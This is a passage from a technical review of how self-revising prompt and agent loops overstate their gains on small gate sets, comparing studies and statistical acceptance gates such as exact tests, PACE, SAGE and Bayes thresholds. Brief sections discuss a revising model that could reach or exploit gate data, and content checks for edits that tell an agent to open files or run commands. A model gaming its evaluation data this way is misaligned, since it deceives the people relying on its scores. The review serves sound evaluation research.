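Madras and colleagues used a related bound on a hate-speech task with 150 to 300 examples. They first told the language model what kind of prompt to expect, which cut the surprise of one handwritten prompt from 40 to 27. Searching for the prompt with the lowest bound produced "Is this hate speech?", with a surprise of 17. The bound guaranteed an error below 46.8%, and the test error was 11.2%. Searching for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question with the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound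 of 163%. These results are consistent with surprising prompts overfitting more, but the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap.

The argument works best for short prompts and plentiful data. With only 20 images per category, Akinwande and colleagues found an error of 2.0% on the training images and 13.8% on the test images. For a task with 100 categories, the errors were 15.6% and 36.7%. The bound also assumes independent cases scored right or wrong, but trading profits have no fixed limits and market conditions persist from one day to the next. Finally, the probabilities must not depend on the data, but a language model that has read about the markets of 2024 will assign too high a probability to rules that suit 2024.

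### Do informed proposals change the odds?

Kvasiuk and colleagues offer a different argument, based on a language model's prior knowledge. They agree that generating random trading models and keeping the best would be a sophisticated form of p-hacking, or testing repeatedly until something looks significant. But they argue that a language model's proposals should be better than random because it can draw on economics and research on what predicts returns. If so, more of the revisions that pass a gate will be real improvements.

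But much of that research came from past searches through the same kind of data. A model trained on text about the Monday effect may rate the invented agent's Monday rule as well informed, even though the calendar rules that Sullivan and colleagues tested did not hold up. Kvasiuk and colleagues note that the paper on QuantEvolve, a similar system, admits that it did not check whether the system's hypotheses reflected established theory or "post-hoc rationalizations for data-mined patterns".

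Kvasiuk and colleagues propose scoring each new best version on data that play no part in the search, which could separate the two views. If the loop is only fitting noise, the gate score will keep rising while the score on the unseen data stays flat or falls. Both scores should rise if the proposals contain real insight. Their own held-out profits rose, but *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) could not distinguish any of its model-written strategies from luck after accounting for the number of trials.

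The later part of the curve matters most, because a loop may fix real faults in its first rounds and fit noise afterwards. The score should also adjust for risk, and the curve should not determine when the loop stops.

As a control, researchers could also shuffle the daily returns across dates, so that neither news nor past prices can predict them, and run the same loop again. If the gate score rises almost as much on the shuffled history as on the real one, the model's knowledge does little to stop it from fitting noise.

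## How large is the gap on tasks with checkable answers?

Measuring how inflated a revision loop's own scores are requires a good estimate of how well the policy really performs. A trading agent that learns from 2024 and is tested on 2025 has only one market history for each year, but an agent that answers questions with known answers can be tested on hundreds of new ones. Researchers can then check how far the loop's scores are from the policy's real performance.

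Hu and Tang designed their main study for this purpose. Small Qwen models, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types, sorting messages to a bank into 77 types, and solving school-level maths problems. Each run began with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four revisions. Greedy acceptance compared them on the same 16, 64 or 256 gate questions throughout the run. A final holdout of 600 questions provided an estimate of true accuracy.

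Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the runs. They ran each combination with eight random seeds, which determine what varies by chance in a run, including which gate questions are used.

### Inflation shrinks as the gate data grow

| Model size and task | Inflation, 16 gate questions | Inflation, 64 | Inflation, 256 | True gain, 16 | True gain, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, question types | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
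| 7 billion, question types | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, bank messages | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, maths | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Averaged over the eight seeds, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the gate data than on the held-out questions when the gate had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. These gaps are roughly what one would expect from sampling error, since an instruction that gets half of all questions right has a standard error of 12.5 points on 16 questions and 3.1 points on 256.

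Nearly all the apparent progress on the bank messages was noise. With 16 gate questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. More gate data removed most of this inflation but did not produce a better instruction, because the model rarely wrote one. On question types, real improvements were possible, and the larger gate set helped the loop find them.

The number of seeds also matters. In an exploratory study with three seeds, the loop with 16 gate questions lost 5.4 points of true accuracy on the bank messages. With eight new seeds, the loss was 0.6 points, well within the margin of error.

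### GEPA and MIPROv2 with small validation sets

Hu and Tang also tested two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites the prompt as it goes, while MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of candidate instructions at the start and then searches among them. For both, a 4-billion-parameter model answered the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts. The table compares the gain on the validation questions with the gain on the 600 held-out questions. The last two rows are for Hu and Tang's own loop, in which the same 4-billion-parameter model did both the answering and the revising.

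| Search and starting prompt | Task | Reported / true gain, 16 gate questions | Reported / true gain, 256 gate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | Question types | 45.0 / 18.5 | 17.0 / 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Bank messages | 22.5 / 3.7 | 4.5 / 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Question types | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Bank messages | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |
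| GEPA, strong prompt | Question types | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong prompt | Bank messages | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| Own loop, strong prompt | Question types | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| Own loop, strong prompt | Bank messages | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |

The starting prompt can also score too high or too low on a small gate set by chance, so an overstated gain differs slightly from inflation. In the MIPROv2 runs on question types, the starting prompt's score on different sets of 16 questions ranged from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 points above it. Comparing gains removes this offset, which would otherwise hide some of the overstatement or add to it.

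With 16 gate questions, the validation scores that GEPA uses to choose prompts overstated its gain by 26.5 points on question types and 18.8 points on bank messages. The original GEPA paper reported gains on separate test sets, so these figures do not undermine them.

The larger gate set made GEPA's scores much more accurate, but its prompts were no better. Both setups had a budget of 2,250 scored answers, which was enough to collect 91 versions of the prompt with 16 gate questions but only 9 with 256. The much wider search with the smaller set seems to have made up for the worse choices. MIPROv2 had almost the same candidates to choose from with either set, and the larger one doubled its true gain on question types, with an improvement in all five seeds. But scoring the candidates on the larger set took 16 times as much work.

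### A small gap with only three revisions

Mitra and Mahmud also used small validation sets, of 14 to 32 questions, but found a much smaller gap. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on tasks that included law, maths, following precise instructions and removing private details from requests. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on the test questions, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

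One likely reason is that each run produced at most three revisions, so there were few chances to select one that scored well by luck. Eight of the runs also kept the last revision regardless of its score. Their average gap was 4.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for the runs that chose by validation score, although selection alone would make the gap larger in the runs that chose by score. Both groups also used the validation questions as feedback, which may have contributed to the gaps. The figures are very imprecise. Each configuration had only one seed, and the overall gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 2 points, so there may have been no gap.

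Mitra and Mahmud also counted how many wrong answers each new prompt corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether statements were hearsay, the new prompt raised validation accuracy from 68% to 80%, but on the 49 test questions it corrected eight answers and made nine wrong. The other model gained 20 percentage points on validation for the same task, but on the test its new prompt corrected seven answers and made six wrong.

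These counts help explain why small validation gates are noisy. A revision can change a third of the answers without making the prompt better. If 35% of the answers to 25 validation questions change, and each change is equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, the net change in correct answers has a standard error of about three questions, or 12 points. That is as large as GPT-4o-mini's apparent validation gain.

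### Strong starting prompts leave less to gain

A poor starting prompt can make a weak gate look reliable. When Hu and Tang started their 4-billion-parameter model from a one-sentence prompt, it gained 37 to 39 points of true accuracy on question types regardless of gate set size, nearly all of it in the first round of rewriting. Even 16 questions are usually enough to detect an improvement that large.

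They then restarted the loop from an instruction that one of these runs had produced. On question types, only 5% of further revisions helped, and the average revision lowered accuracy by 14 points. With 16 gate questions, the measured gain was still 14.8 points (see table), although true accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On the bank messages, 45% of revisions helped, but only 5% helped by more than 2 points. Differences that small are hard to detect even with 256 questions.

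The results from strong starting prompts are less certain than the main ones. Hu and Tang added four of the eight seeds for their own loop after seeing the results of the first four. The GEPA runs had five seeds.

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger loss from optimisation. Singh reimplemented GEPA and used it to revise a prompt for difficult maths problems, with 30 training problems and no separate gate data. On 50 test problems, the revised prompts averaged 34.0% over five seeds, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. A handwritten prompt that set out how to work through the problem scored 70.0%. According to Singh, the failures among the 30 training problems were too similar to one another and pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

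However, the paper gives conflicting figures for the original prompt. In the one run reported round by round, the original prompt got 33.3% of the training problems right and the revised prompt got 40.0%. The discussion also puts the original prompt's accuracy at about 33%. If the 34.0% came from the same scoring method as these figures, GEPA barely improved test accuracy but did no serious harm. Harder training problems could also explain the conflict, but a random split would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. Some of the reported training scores are also impossible with 30 problems, a discrepancy the paper flags for checking.

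The revised and original prompts both averaged 79.2% on a second set of logic problems. The 28-point drop on maths therefore needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as typical of prompt optimisation.

### Noisy graders and changing outputs

Some tasks have correct answers but still need judgement to score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scored zero, and any other answer scored from 0 to 1, depending mostly on whether the citations worked, were relevant and supported the claims. Language models judged relevance and support, and agreed with a human about 80% of the time on a small sample.

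The optimiser had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The final test used 500 tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The prompts improved on the test tasks in all three runs, but on average the test gain was only half the validation gain. Much of this shortfall is consistent with selecting revisions on a small sample. In the first run, the test gain had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. If that run's six revisions were equally good and had independent errors, choosing the highest-scoring one would overstate the gain by about 0.08.

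Answers copied from the training tasks made up close to half of the winning prompts, but they lengthened the prompts without improving them and do not seem to explain the gap. They could not have helped much on the validation tasks, which covered different topics. Lumer and colleagues also tested the winning prompts on the exact training questions whose answers they might contain, and the gain was 0.090, close to the 0.079 on new topics.

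Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selecting on a small sample with a noisy judge. In a separate experiment, they averaged three scores from each judge, but the gap did not shrink. It was 0.049, compared with 0.043 for single scoring. Averaging repeated scores cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of 24 tasks, so these figures suggest that the small number of tasks mattered more than inconsistency between judgements, though each figure comes from only two runs.

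The system being scored can also add noise, even when the grader is exact. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved pipelines in which one small language model writes Python code, a program tests it, and another model tries to fix any errors. The search changed the models, settings and number of repair stages at random, and picked prompts from a fixed list. In each generation, it scored 20 pipelines on 25 programming problems. The tests gave a pass or fail, but the models could write different code each time.

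Scoring each pipeline only once inflated the results by 5% to 7%. For the final comparison, McAndrews ran the best evolved pipeline five times on all 164 problems. It solved 98.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 between runs. With that much variation, rerunning the same pipeline on 25 problems would typically change its score by about 5 percentage points. A simple hand-built loop solved 94.0 problems, so the evolved pipeline's advantage was not much larger than the variation between runs. No language model wrote the changes in this search, so selection alone was enough to produce the inflation.

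Hu and Tang found some of this noise even when they set their models to always choose the most likely next word. On the maths task, up to 9.8% of answers under the starting instruction changed between right and wrong from one run to another, probably because the server batched the questions differently.

### Unseen data of a different kind

Test results can also fall short of validation results because the test cases come from different sources. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve the design of safety probes at Google DeepMind. These probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve rewrote an existing design to reduce a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. One resulting probe beat the baseline designs on the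 test data, with a bootstrap probability above 95%.

The validation data contained short harmless prompts and short attacks. The test data also included long documents, conversations with several turns and attempts to trick the model. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different because a probe in real use will be run on all of these kinds of input. However, a gap between validation and test scores would mix the effect of selection with the effect of the change in data. Separating the two would require another set of unseen prompts from the same sources as the validation data.

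### Checking the final gain on 64 unused questions

Scoring the original and final instructions on a small final holdout gives an unbiased estimate of a loop's progress. Hu and Tang tested this audit on 151 runs with 16 gate questions. The loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. An audit on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. It required 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number needed to score the revisions during the search.

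An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. So although the audit could correct the average over many runs, it often could not show whether a particular run had made progress.

For loops with 256 gate questions, the audit was less accurate than the loop's own report. The audit's typical error was 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the report. The report overstated the gain by only 1.8 points on average, and a biased estimate from 256 questions can be more accurate than an unbiased one from 64. Doubling the audit to 128 questions reduced its typical error to 5.1 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

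## How does a held-out validation gate decide?

A gate accepts or rejects each revision based on a noisy measurement, so it can make two kinds of error. It can make a false acceptance, or it can reject a revision that really improves performance, which is a *missed improvement*. With a fixed amount of gate data, a stricter gate makes fewer false acceptances but misses more improvements.

If the gate data measure a revision's gain with a standard error of 6 percentage points, a gate that accepts any positive measured gain lets through half of the revisions with no true gain and rejects 16% of those with a true gain of 6 points. Requiring a measured gain of at least 9.9 points cuts false acceptances to 5%, but the gate then rejects 74% of the 6-point improvements. Four times as much gate data would halve the standard error. A threshold of 4.9 points would then keep false acceptances at 5%,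 and the gate would reject 36% of the 6-point improvements.

### Splitting the data

The feedback data, gate data and final holdout must not share examples, even under different labels. Hu and Tang separated their final holdout by question number, but later found that 12 holdout questions in the question-type task also appeared word for word in the remaining pool. Of the 144 runs on that task, 58 had used at least one of these duplicates as feedback or gate data. Removing the duplicates from the 600-question holdout did not change the main conclusions.

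A trade can also span two periods. A position opened in December 2023 and sold in January 2024 affects the results of both years. Leaving a gap between the periods at least as long as the longest trade prevents this overlap. *Hard to Fool* (2026), which describes a search for trading rules, uses three periods in sequence and marks the last one as used for a candidate once anyone has read the candidate's result on it.

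The revising model may also learn about the gate data from reports of earlier decisions. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes programs that edit its own weights. It can see how earlier candidates scored on the gate problems, how many problems each one fixed or broke, and the IDs of those problems, but it can't read the problems or their answers. This prevents copying, but the model still receives far more than one bit per decision. It could use this information to combine candidates that fixed different problems, much like the majority vote of random rules described earlier.

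A revising model with access to files might also find the gate data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by giving its revising model no tools, no files and no memory of earlier rounds. A controlling program passes the model all the text it needs.

Splitting the data helps only if the gate can measure how a revision would have performed. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) uses recorded conversations with a sales assistant. A revised assistant would answer differently, but the customer's recorded reply was to the old answer. Zhao and Jiang therefore evolve instructions for predicting whether the recorded answer satisfied the customer, since those predictions can be scored against the recorded replies. The resulting instructions may suggest ways to improve the assistant, but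 new answers still need testing on people. A trading backtest avoids this problem only if the agent's orders are too small to move prices.

### Greedy acceptance and fixed margins

Consider two revisions scored on the same 40 gate questions. One fixes five questions that the incumbent got wrong and breaks three that it got right. The other fixes eight and breaks none. With w for the number fixed, ℓ for the number broken and n for the number of gate questions, the measured gain is

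$$\hat\Delta=\frac{w-\ell}{n}$$

This gives 5 points for the first revision and 20 for the second. Greedy acceptance requires only that $\hat\Delta>0$, so both pass.

A fixed margin requires $\hat\Delta\ge\delta$ instead. With δ at 10 points, only the second revision passes. But the right margin depends on how many answers a revision changes. When the true gain is small, the standard error is roughly √(q/n), where q is the share of answers that change. The standard error is about 7 points for a revision that changes 8 of 40 answers and about 3.5 for one that changes 2. A revision that changes only 2 answers could never pass a 10-point margin, because correcting both adds only 5 points.

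Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessEvolve*, combine a margin with a limit on damage to earlier work. Their system, developed at Huawei, rewrites an agent's prompts, skills, tools and code after each batch of 40 training tasks. A revision must satisfy

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(B_j)-\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(B_j)\ge\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(B_l)-\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(B_l)\le\varepsilon$$

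where B_j is the current batch and B_l is each of the two batches before it. They set δ to 0 and ε to 0.025, so a revision can pass without improving the current batch at all, and it can cost one correct answer on each earlier batch. The revising model has also just read the failures in the current batch. This check is therefore better at catching damage than luck. A separate validation set comes in only after each pass through the training tasks, when the system keeps whichever accepted version scores best on it.

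Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSpec*, apply margins to repeated runs. If g_k is the number of questions fixed minus the number broken in run k, a revision needs

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} g_k\ge G_{\text{pool}} \quad\text{and}\quad \min_k g_k\ge G_{\min}$$

With G_min at zero, a revision can pass only if no run shows a net loss. Repeating the runs filters out luck in the model's answers, but not luck in which questions the gate set contains. The total also includes the score from the initial run, which is biased upwards because it was used to shortlist the revision.

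### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

When a model writes several revisions per round, the gate can use different data to choose the best one and to test it. Hu and Tang call this select-then-confirm. They split the gate data into halves A and B, pick the revision with the highest gain on A, and accept it only if it also beats the incumbent on B:

$$\hat k=\arg\max_k \hat\Delta_k^{A},\qquad \text{accept if } \hat\Delta_{\hat k}^{B}>0$$

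The score on B played no part in choosing the winner, so the choice does not inflate it. Suppose a model writes four revisions that each make the policy worse by one standard error of the score on the full gate data. If the errors in their scores are independent, greedy acceptance keeps one of them in about half of all rounds, as calculated earlier. Select-then-confirm keeps one in about 24% of rounds, even though scores on each half are noisier than scores on the full data.

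But a useless revision still has about an even chance of passing the second half. Choosing on less data also makes it more likely that the best revision loses to a worse one.

### The paired exact test

Greedy acceptance treats a revision with five fixes and three breaks the same as one with two fixes and none broken. The second record is less likely to be luck. If a revision makes no difference on average, each changed answer is as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. Unchanged answers give no information about which version is better. The exact form of McNemar's test therefore calculates the probability of at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses:

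$$p=\Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(w+\ell,\tfrac12\right)\ge w\right]$$

For five fixes and three breaks,

$$p=\frac{56+28+8+1}{256}\approx 0.36$$

Suppose two revisions each change eight answers on the held-out set. The first fixes five and breaks three, and the second fixes all eight. A useless revision, equally likely to fix or break each answer, would fix at least five of the eight more than a third of the time. It would fix all eight with probability 1/256, or about 0.004. A gate at the 5% level therefore rejects the first revision and accepts the second.

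The 5% level only holds if the number of questions is fixed in advance. Calculating p after every question and stopping as soon as it drops below 5% would save computation on obvious improvements, but each check gives a useless revision another chance to pass. Under this procedure, a useless revision has a 7.9% chance of passing within its first 13 changed answers, and the chance keeps growing after that.

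### PACE and the betting test

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a gate in June 2026 that allows a check after every question. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction β of it on each changed answer being a fix. The procedure is:

1. Run the incumbent and the revision on the same gate question.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, go to the next question.
3. Multiply the wealth E by 1 + β if the revision fixed the question, or by 1 − β if it broke it.
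4. Accept the revision as soon as E reaches 1/α. If the questions run out first, reject it.

ZayxShawn sets β to 0.5 and α to 5%, so a fix multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a break halves it, and the threshold is 20. Eight fixes in a row pass with a wealth of 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, while seven reach only 17.1. The revision with five fixes and three breaks ends at 0.95, and its wealth would peak at 7.6 even if all five fixes came first.

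The threshold follows because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, even by choosing when to stop. If a revision is no better than the incumbent, the average wealth at any stopping time is at most 1. Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process. Suppose the wealth reaches 1/α with probability P. Those cases alone contribute at least P/α to the average, so P/α ≤ 1 and therefore P ≤ α, a result known as Ville's inequality. The test is called *anytime-valid* because it allows stopping at any time.

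The fixed bet has a cost that ZayxShawn does not discuss. Suppose 60% of a revision's changed answers are fixes, so it really is an improvement. The average logarithm of the wealth changes by

$$0.6\ln 1.5+0.4\ln 0.5\approx-0.034$$

per changed answer. The wealth therefore shrinks in the long run, and adding more questions does little to help the revision pass. At this bet size, fixes must make up more than about 63% of the changes for the wealth to grow. Smaller bets would suit modest improvements better. Hu and Tang tried a variant in some exploratory runs that sets each bet from the results on earlier questions.

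### SAGE and the price of broken answers

The exact test and PACE count a broken question as exactly as bad as a fixed one is good. *SAGE*, a statistical acceptance gate from September 2026 that is unrelated to the prompt optimiser of the same name described earlier, charges more for breaks. It judges edits to an agent's skill document, and its designers argue that losing an ability the agent already had is worse than failing to gain a new one. A revision must pass three conditions:

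$$w-\lambda\ell>0$$

$$p_\lambda=\Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(w+\ell,\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)\ge w\right]<\alpha$$

$$\frac{\ell}{n_S}\le\tau$$

Here λ is the penalty for each broken question, n_S is the number of questions the incumbent solved, and τ is a cap on the share of those questions that a revision may break. If λ is 2, each break cancels two fixes, so a revision has no net gain or loss when two-thirds of its changes are fixes. The test therefore replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary exact test, and setting λ, α and τ all to 1 gives greedy acceptance.

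With λ at 2, the revision with five fixes and three breaks scores 5 − 6 = −1 and fails. The one with eight fixes passes with p = (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.039. If the incumbent had solved 20 of the 40 questions, the first revision's three breaks would be 15% of those 20, so any cap below 15% would also reject it.

The probability uses "≥" because it must include w itself. With ">", any revision that broke nothing would get a p-value of zero, even if it had fixed only one question or changed nothing. For any α below one half, a revision that passes the test has always more than broken even, so the condition w − λℓ > 0 is redundant. The cap is not redundant, because when there are many changes it can reject a revision that passes the test. For example, a revision with 60 fixes and 15 breaks would pass the test but might break too many solved questions.

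The next table gives the smallest number of fixes each rule requires. The PACE numbers apply when the breaks occur before the wealth reaches 20, and the *SAGE* numbers leave out the cap.

| Questions broken | Greedy acceptance | Exact test, 5% level | PACE, α = 5% | SAGE, λ = 2, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 18 |

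On a gate set of 16 questions, PACE can therefore accept a revision only if it changes at least half of the answers.

### A threshold based on how good revisions usually are

None of these rules accounts for how often the revising model's revisions are good. A small measured gain is probably luck if most of its revisions are harmful, but if most are helpful, rejecting one for lack of proof probably discards an improvement.

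Hu and Tang use a standard Bayesian rule to take this into account. Let μ be the average true effect of the model's revisions, s the standard deviation of those effects and e the standard error of the measured gain. If both the effects and the errors are normally distributed, the expected true gain after seeing the measured gain is

$$\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\left(\hat\Delta-\mu\right)$$

The gate accepts a revision when this is positive, which means

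$$\hat\Delta>-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Greedy acceptance is the best rule only when μ is zero. When revisions are harmful on average, the best threshold is above zero, and it rises as revisions get worse, as the gate data get noisier, or as the revisions become more alike.

In pilot runs on sorting questions into types, Hu and Tang estimated μ at −9.4 points and s at 7.1 for revisions after the first round. With a standard error of 7 points, as in the 40-question example, the threshold is about 9.1 points. The revision that gained 5 points fails because its expected true effect is −2.1 points. The revision that gained 20 points passes, but its expected true gain is only about 5.5 points. Quadrupling the gate data would lower the threshold to 2.3 points.

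For the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt, the pilot estimates were instead +5.6 for μ and 8.6 for s, which gives a threshold of −3.7 points. The formula would accept a revision that scored slightly worse than the incumbent, because first rewrites usually helped and the gate data are noisy. So the Bayes threshold can be looser than greedy acceptance or stricter than a significance test.

If the errors are independent, the rule needs no correction for choosing the best of several revisions, because the expected gain already allows for lucky scores. When the revisions' errors are correlated with the incumbent's, Hu and Tang use a longer formula that also includes the round's average score.

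The rule depends on good estimates of μ and s, which require a pilot run that scores many revisions on a large set of questions. Hu and Tang also tried estimating them from the loop's own history. In a development run, the estimate of s collapsed, so the formula gave almost no weight to the measured gains and the gate accepted revisions that had scored worse than the incumbent. They then required the measured gain to be positive. Even with perfect estimates, the rule maximises only the expected gain of the current round and does not account for how an accepted revision affects later rounds.

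### Checking the text of a revision

A gate can also reject a revision for its content. In HarnessEvolve, a language model compares each edited file with the training tasks that the agent failed and scores from 0 to 1 how much the edit copies questions and their answers. The system rejects edits that score above 0.8 or add more than five worked examples to a file. The revising model receives the reason for a rejection and can try again up to three times. In a test on one task, removing these checks lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 80.1%.

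The limit of five applies to each edit, so a long series of edits could still fill a prompt with examples. Narrow rules can also pass, such as the invented agent's Monday rule, which copies no question and adds no example but depends on four past trades.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* uses ordinary code for its basic checks. The code limits how many examples and edits each round can add, searches for text that tells the agent to open files or run commands, and confirms that the revised prompt still has the required output format. A revision that fails any of these checks is rejected, even if a language model later approves it.

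*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a more active check. Each revision states when a new rule applies and what it should achieve, and the gate tests the rule on cases designed to make a bad rule fail. One proposed rule told an agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule helped with the intended requests, but the gate sent it back for refinement because it was too broad. A similar check of the Monday rule would test it on Mondays other than the four it was based on.

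### When the score is a series of returns

A day of trading has no right or wrong answer. Counting a day as fixed whenever the revision earns more than the incumbent ignores the size of the gains and losses. A revision that earns slightly more on 60% of days can still lose money overall if it does much worse on the other 40%.

The gate should instead keep the size of each difference. *Recursive Code Evolution for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2026) does this for programs that transmit images, whose scores combine accuracy with transmission and computing costs. It resamples the validation images with replacement 2,000 times and recalculates the revision's gain over the incumbent each time. A revision needs a gain above 0.005, and the fifth percentile of the recalculated gains must be above zero. This method, the paired bootstrap, treats the images as independent. Because trading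 days are not independent, *What survives honest evaluation?* resamples blocks of consecutive days when it compares a strategy's returns with those of buying and holding.

The comparison remains noisy. The invented agent's Monday rule raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.24. With the correlation of 0.95 assumed earlier, the difference between two versions' one-year ratios has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32. Even on unseen data, a useless revision would gain at least 0.24 about 22% of the time. A test at the 5% level would require a gain of about 0.52.

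The gate must also test the quantity the owner cares about. Halving every position halves the average excess return but leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. A test of average daily returns could therefore reject a revision that improves the Sharpe ratio while holding more cash. One remedy is to recalculate the Sharpe ratios of the current and revised policies in each bootstrap sample and compare them directly.

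Betting tests can also handle scores that vary in size. If d_t is the revision's return on day t minus the incumbent's, and c is the largest difference that can occur in either direction, the wealth becomes

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\left(1+\beta\,\frac{d_t}{c}\right)$$

The limit c prevents a single bad day from making the wealth negative. Returns have no natural limit, so the owner would have to cap them, and the test would then apply to the capped returns.

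Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed anytime-valid comparisons for scores that arrive over time. These comparisons test whether one forecaster has been better on average, even if the size of its advantage changes from day to day. Choe and Ramdas tried them on baseball and weather forecasts, and *e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) uses the same approach to choose between models of household electricity use. A revision that passes such a test did better on average over the period tested, but a regime change could still reverse its advantage.

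### What the guarantees cover

The exact test limits the chance of accepting a single useless revision if the revision is final before anyone draws the gate questions and the questions are a random sample of the cases that matter. PACE needs the same conditions but allows early stopping. Neither test limits the chance of missing a real improvement, and neither can detect an effect on cases that the gate data leave out. Select-then-confirm and fixed margins have no stated error rate. The Bayes threshold doesn't limit false acceptances either, because it is chosen to maximize expected gain.

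Choosing the best of several revisions before testing it violates the first of these conditions. If four useless revisions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass in 19% of rounds. Dividing α by the number of revisions restores the 5% limit. For PACE with four revisions, this raises the threshold from 20 to 80, so a revision with no breaks needs eleven fixes to pass instead of eight.

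The errors also add up over a long run. ZayxShawn says PACE's guarantee applies to each decision and not to the whole run, so 200 useless revisions could produce ten false acceptances on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) instead describes a gate for changes to an agent's prompts and tools that gives each successive test a smaller share of one overall error budget. This limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the run, but later revisions need much stronger evidence. If a revision's share were 0.05%, PACE would require a wealth of 2,000, or 19 fixes in a row. Sengupta left this gate out of the live experiments on software tasks because it took too long to run.

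*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that controls the error for a whole batch of revisions and can also do so across rounds. BranchCert scores the incumbent and the revisions on gate questions in random order until it can accept a revision or reject them all. This saves computation, but it only predicts the result on the full gate set, so the guarantee does not cover new questions. The revision with five fixes and three breaks does score two questions higher on the 40 questions, so BranchCert could correctly accept it if the required gain were two questions or fewer.

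Reusing the gate data also undermines the guarantees for new cases. Hu and Tang say that reuse invalidates the stated error levels of both the exact test and PACE. *SAGE* therefore limits its guarantee to a single comparison. ZayxShawn offers only experimental evidence for whole loops.

Sengupta describes a broader problem with agents that also produce their own data or tests. The standard proofs assume that the tests stay fixed while the agent changes. If the tests change too, the error rate may still be low, but the proofs no longer establish that.

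## Do stricter gates produce better systems?

A stricter gate can reduce false acceptances, make accuracy vary less between repeated runs of the same loop, and produce a better final policy. The first benefit appears consistently in experiments, but results for the other two conflict.

### PACE with and without something to find

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models. In each round, a separate language model suggested one edit to the prompt, and the gate accepted or rejected it based on 40 school-level maths problems. ZayxShawn then checked each edit on 120 other problems and counted an acceptance as false if accuracy had not risen.

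In one experiment, run with five seeds, the starting prompt included a planted harmful instruction, so deleting it would greatly raise accuracy. In another, run with three seeds, no large improvement was available, and the model's answers varied randomly between attempts. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Model size | Greedy: edits accepted per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: accuracy change | PACE: edits accepted per run | PACE: accuracy change |
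|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Planted improvement | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| Nothing large to gain | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
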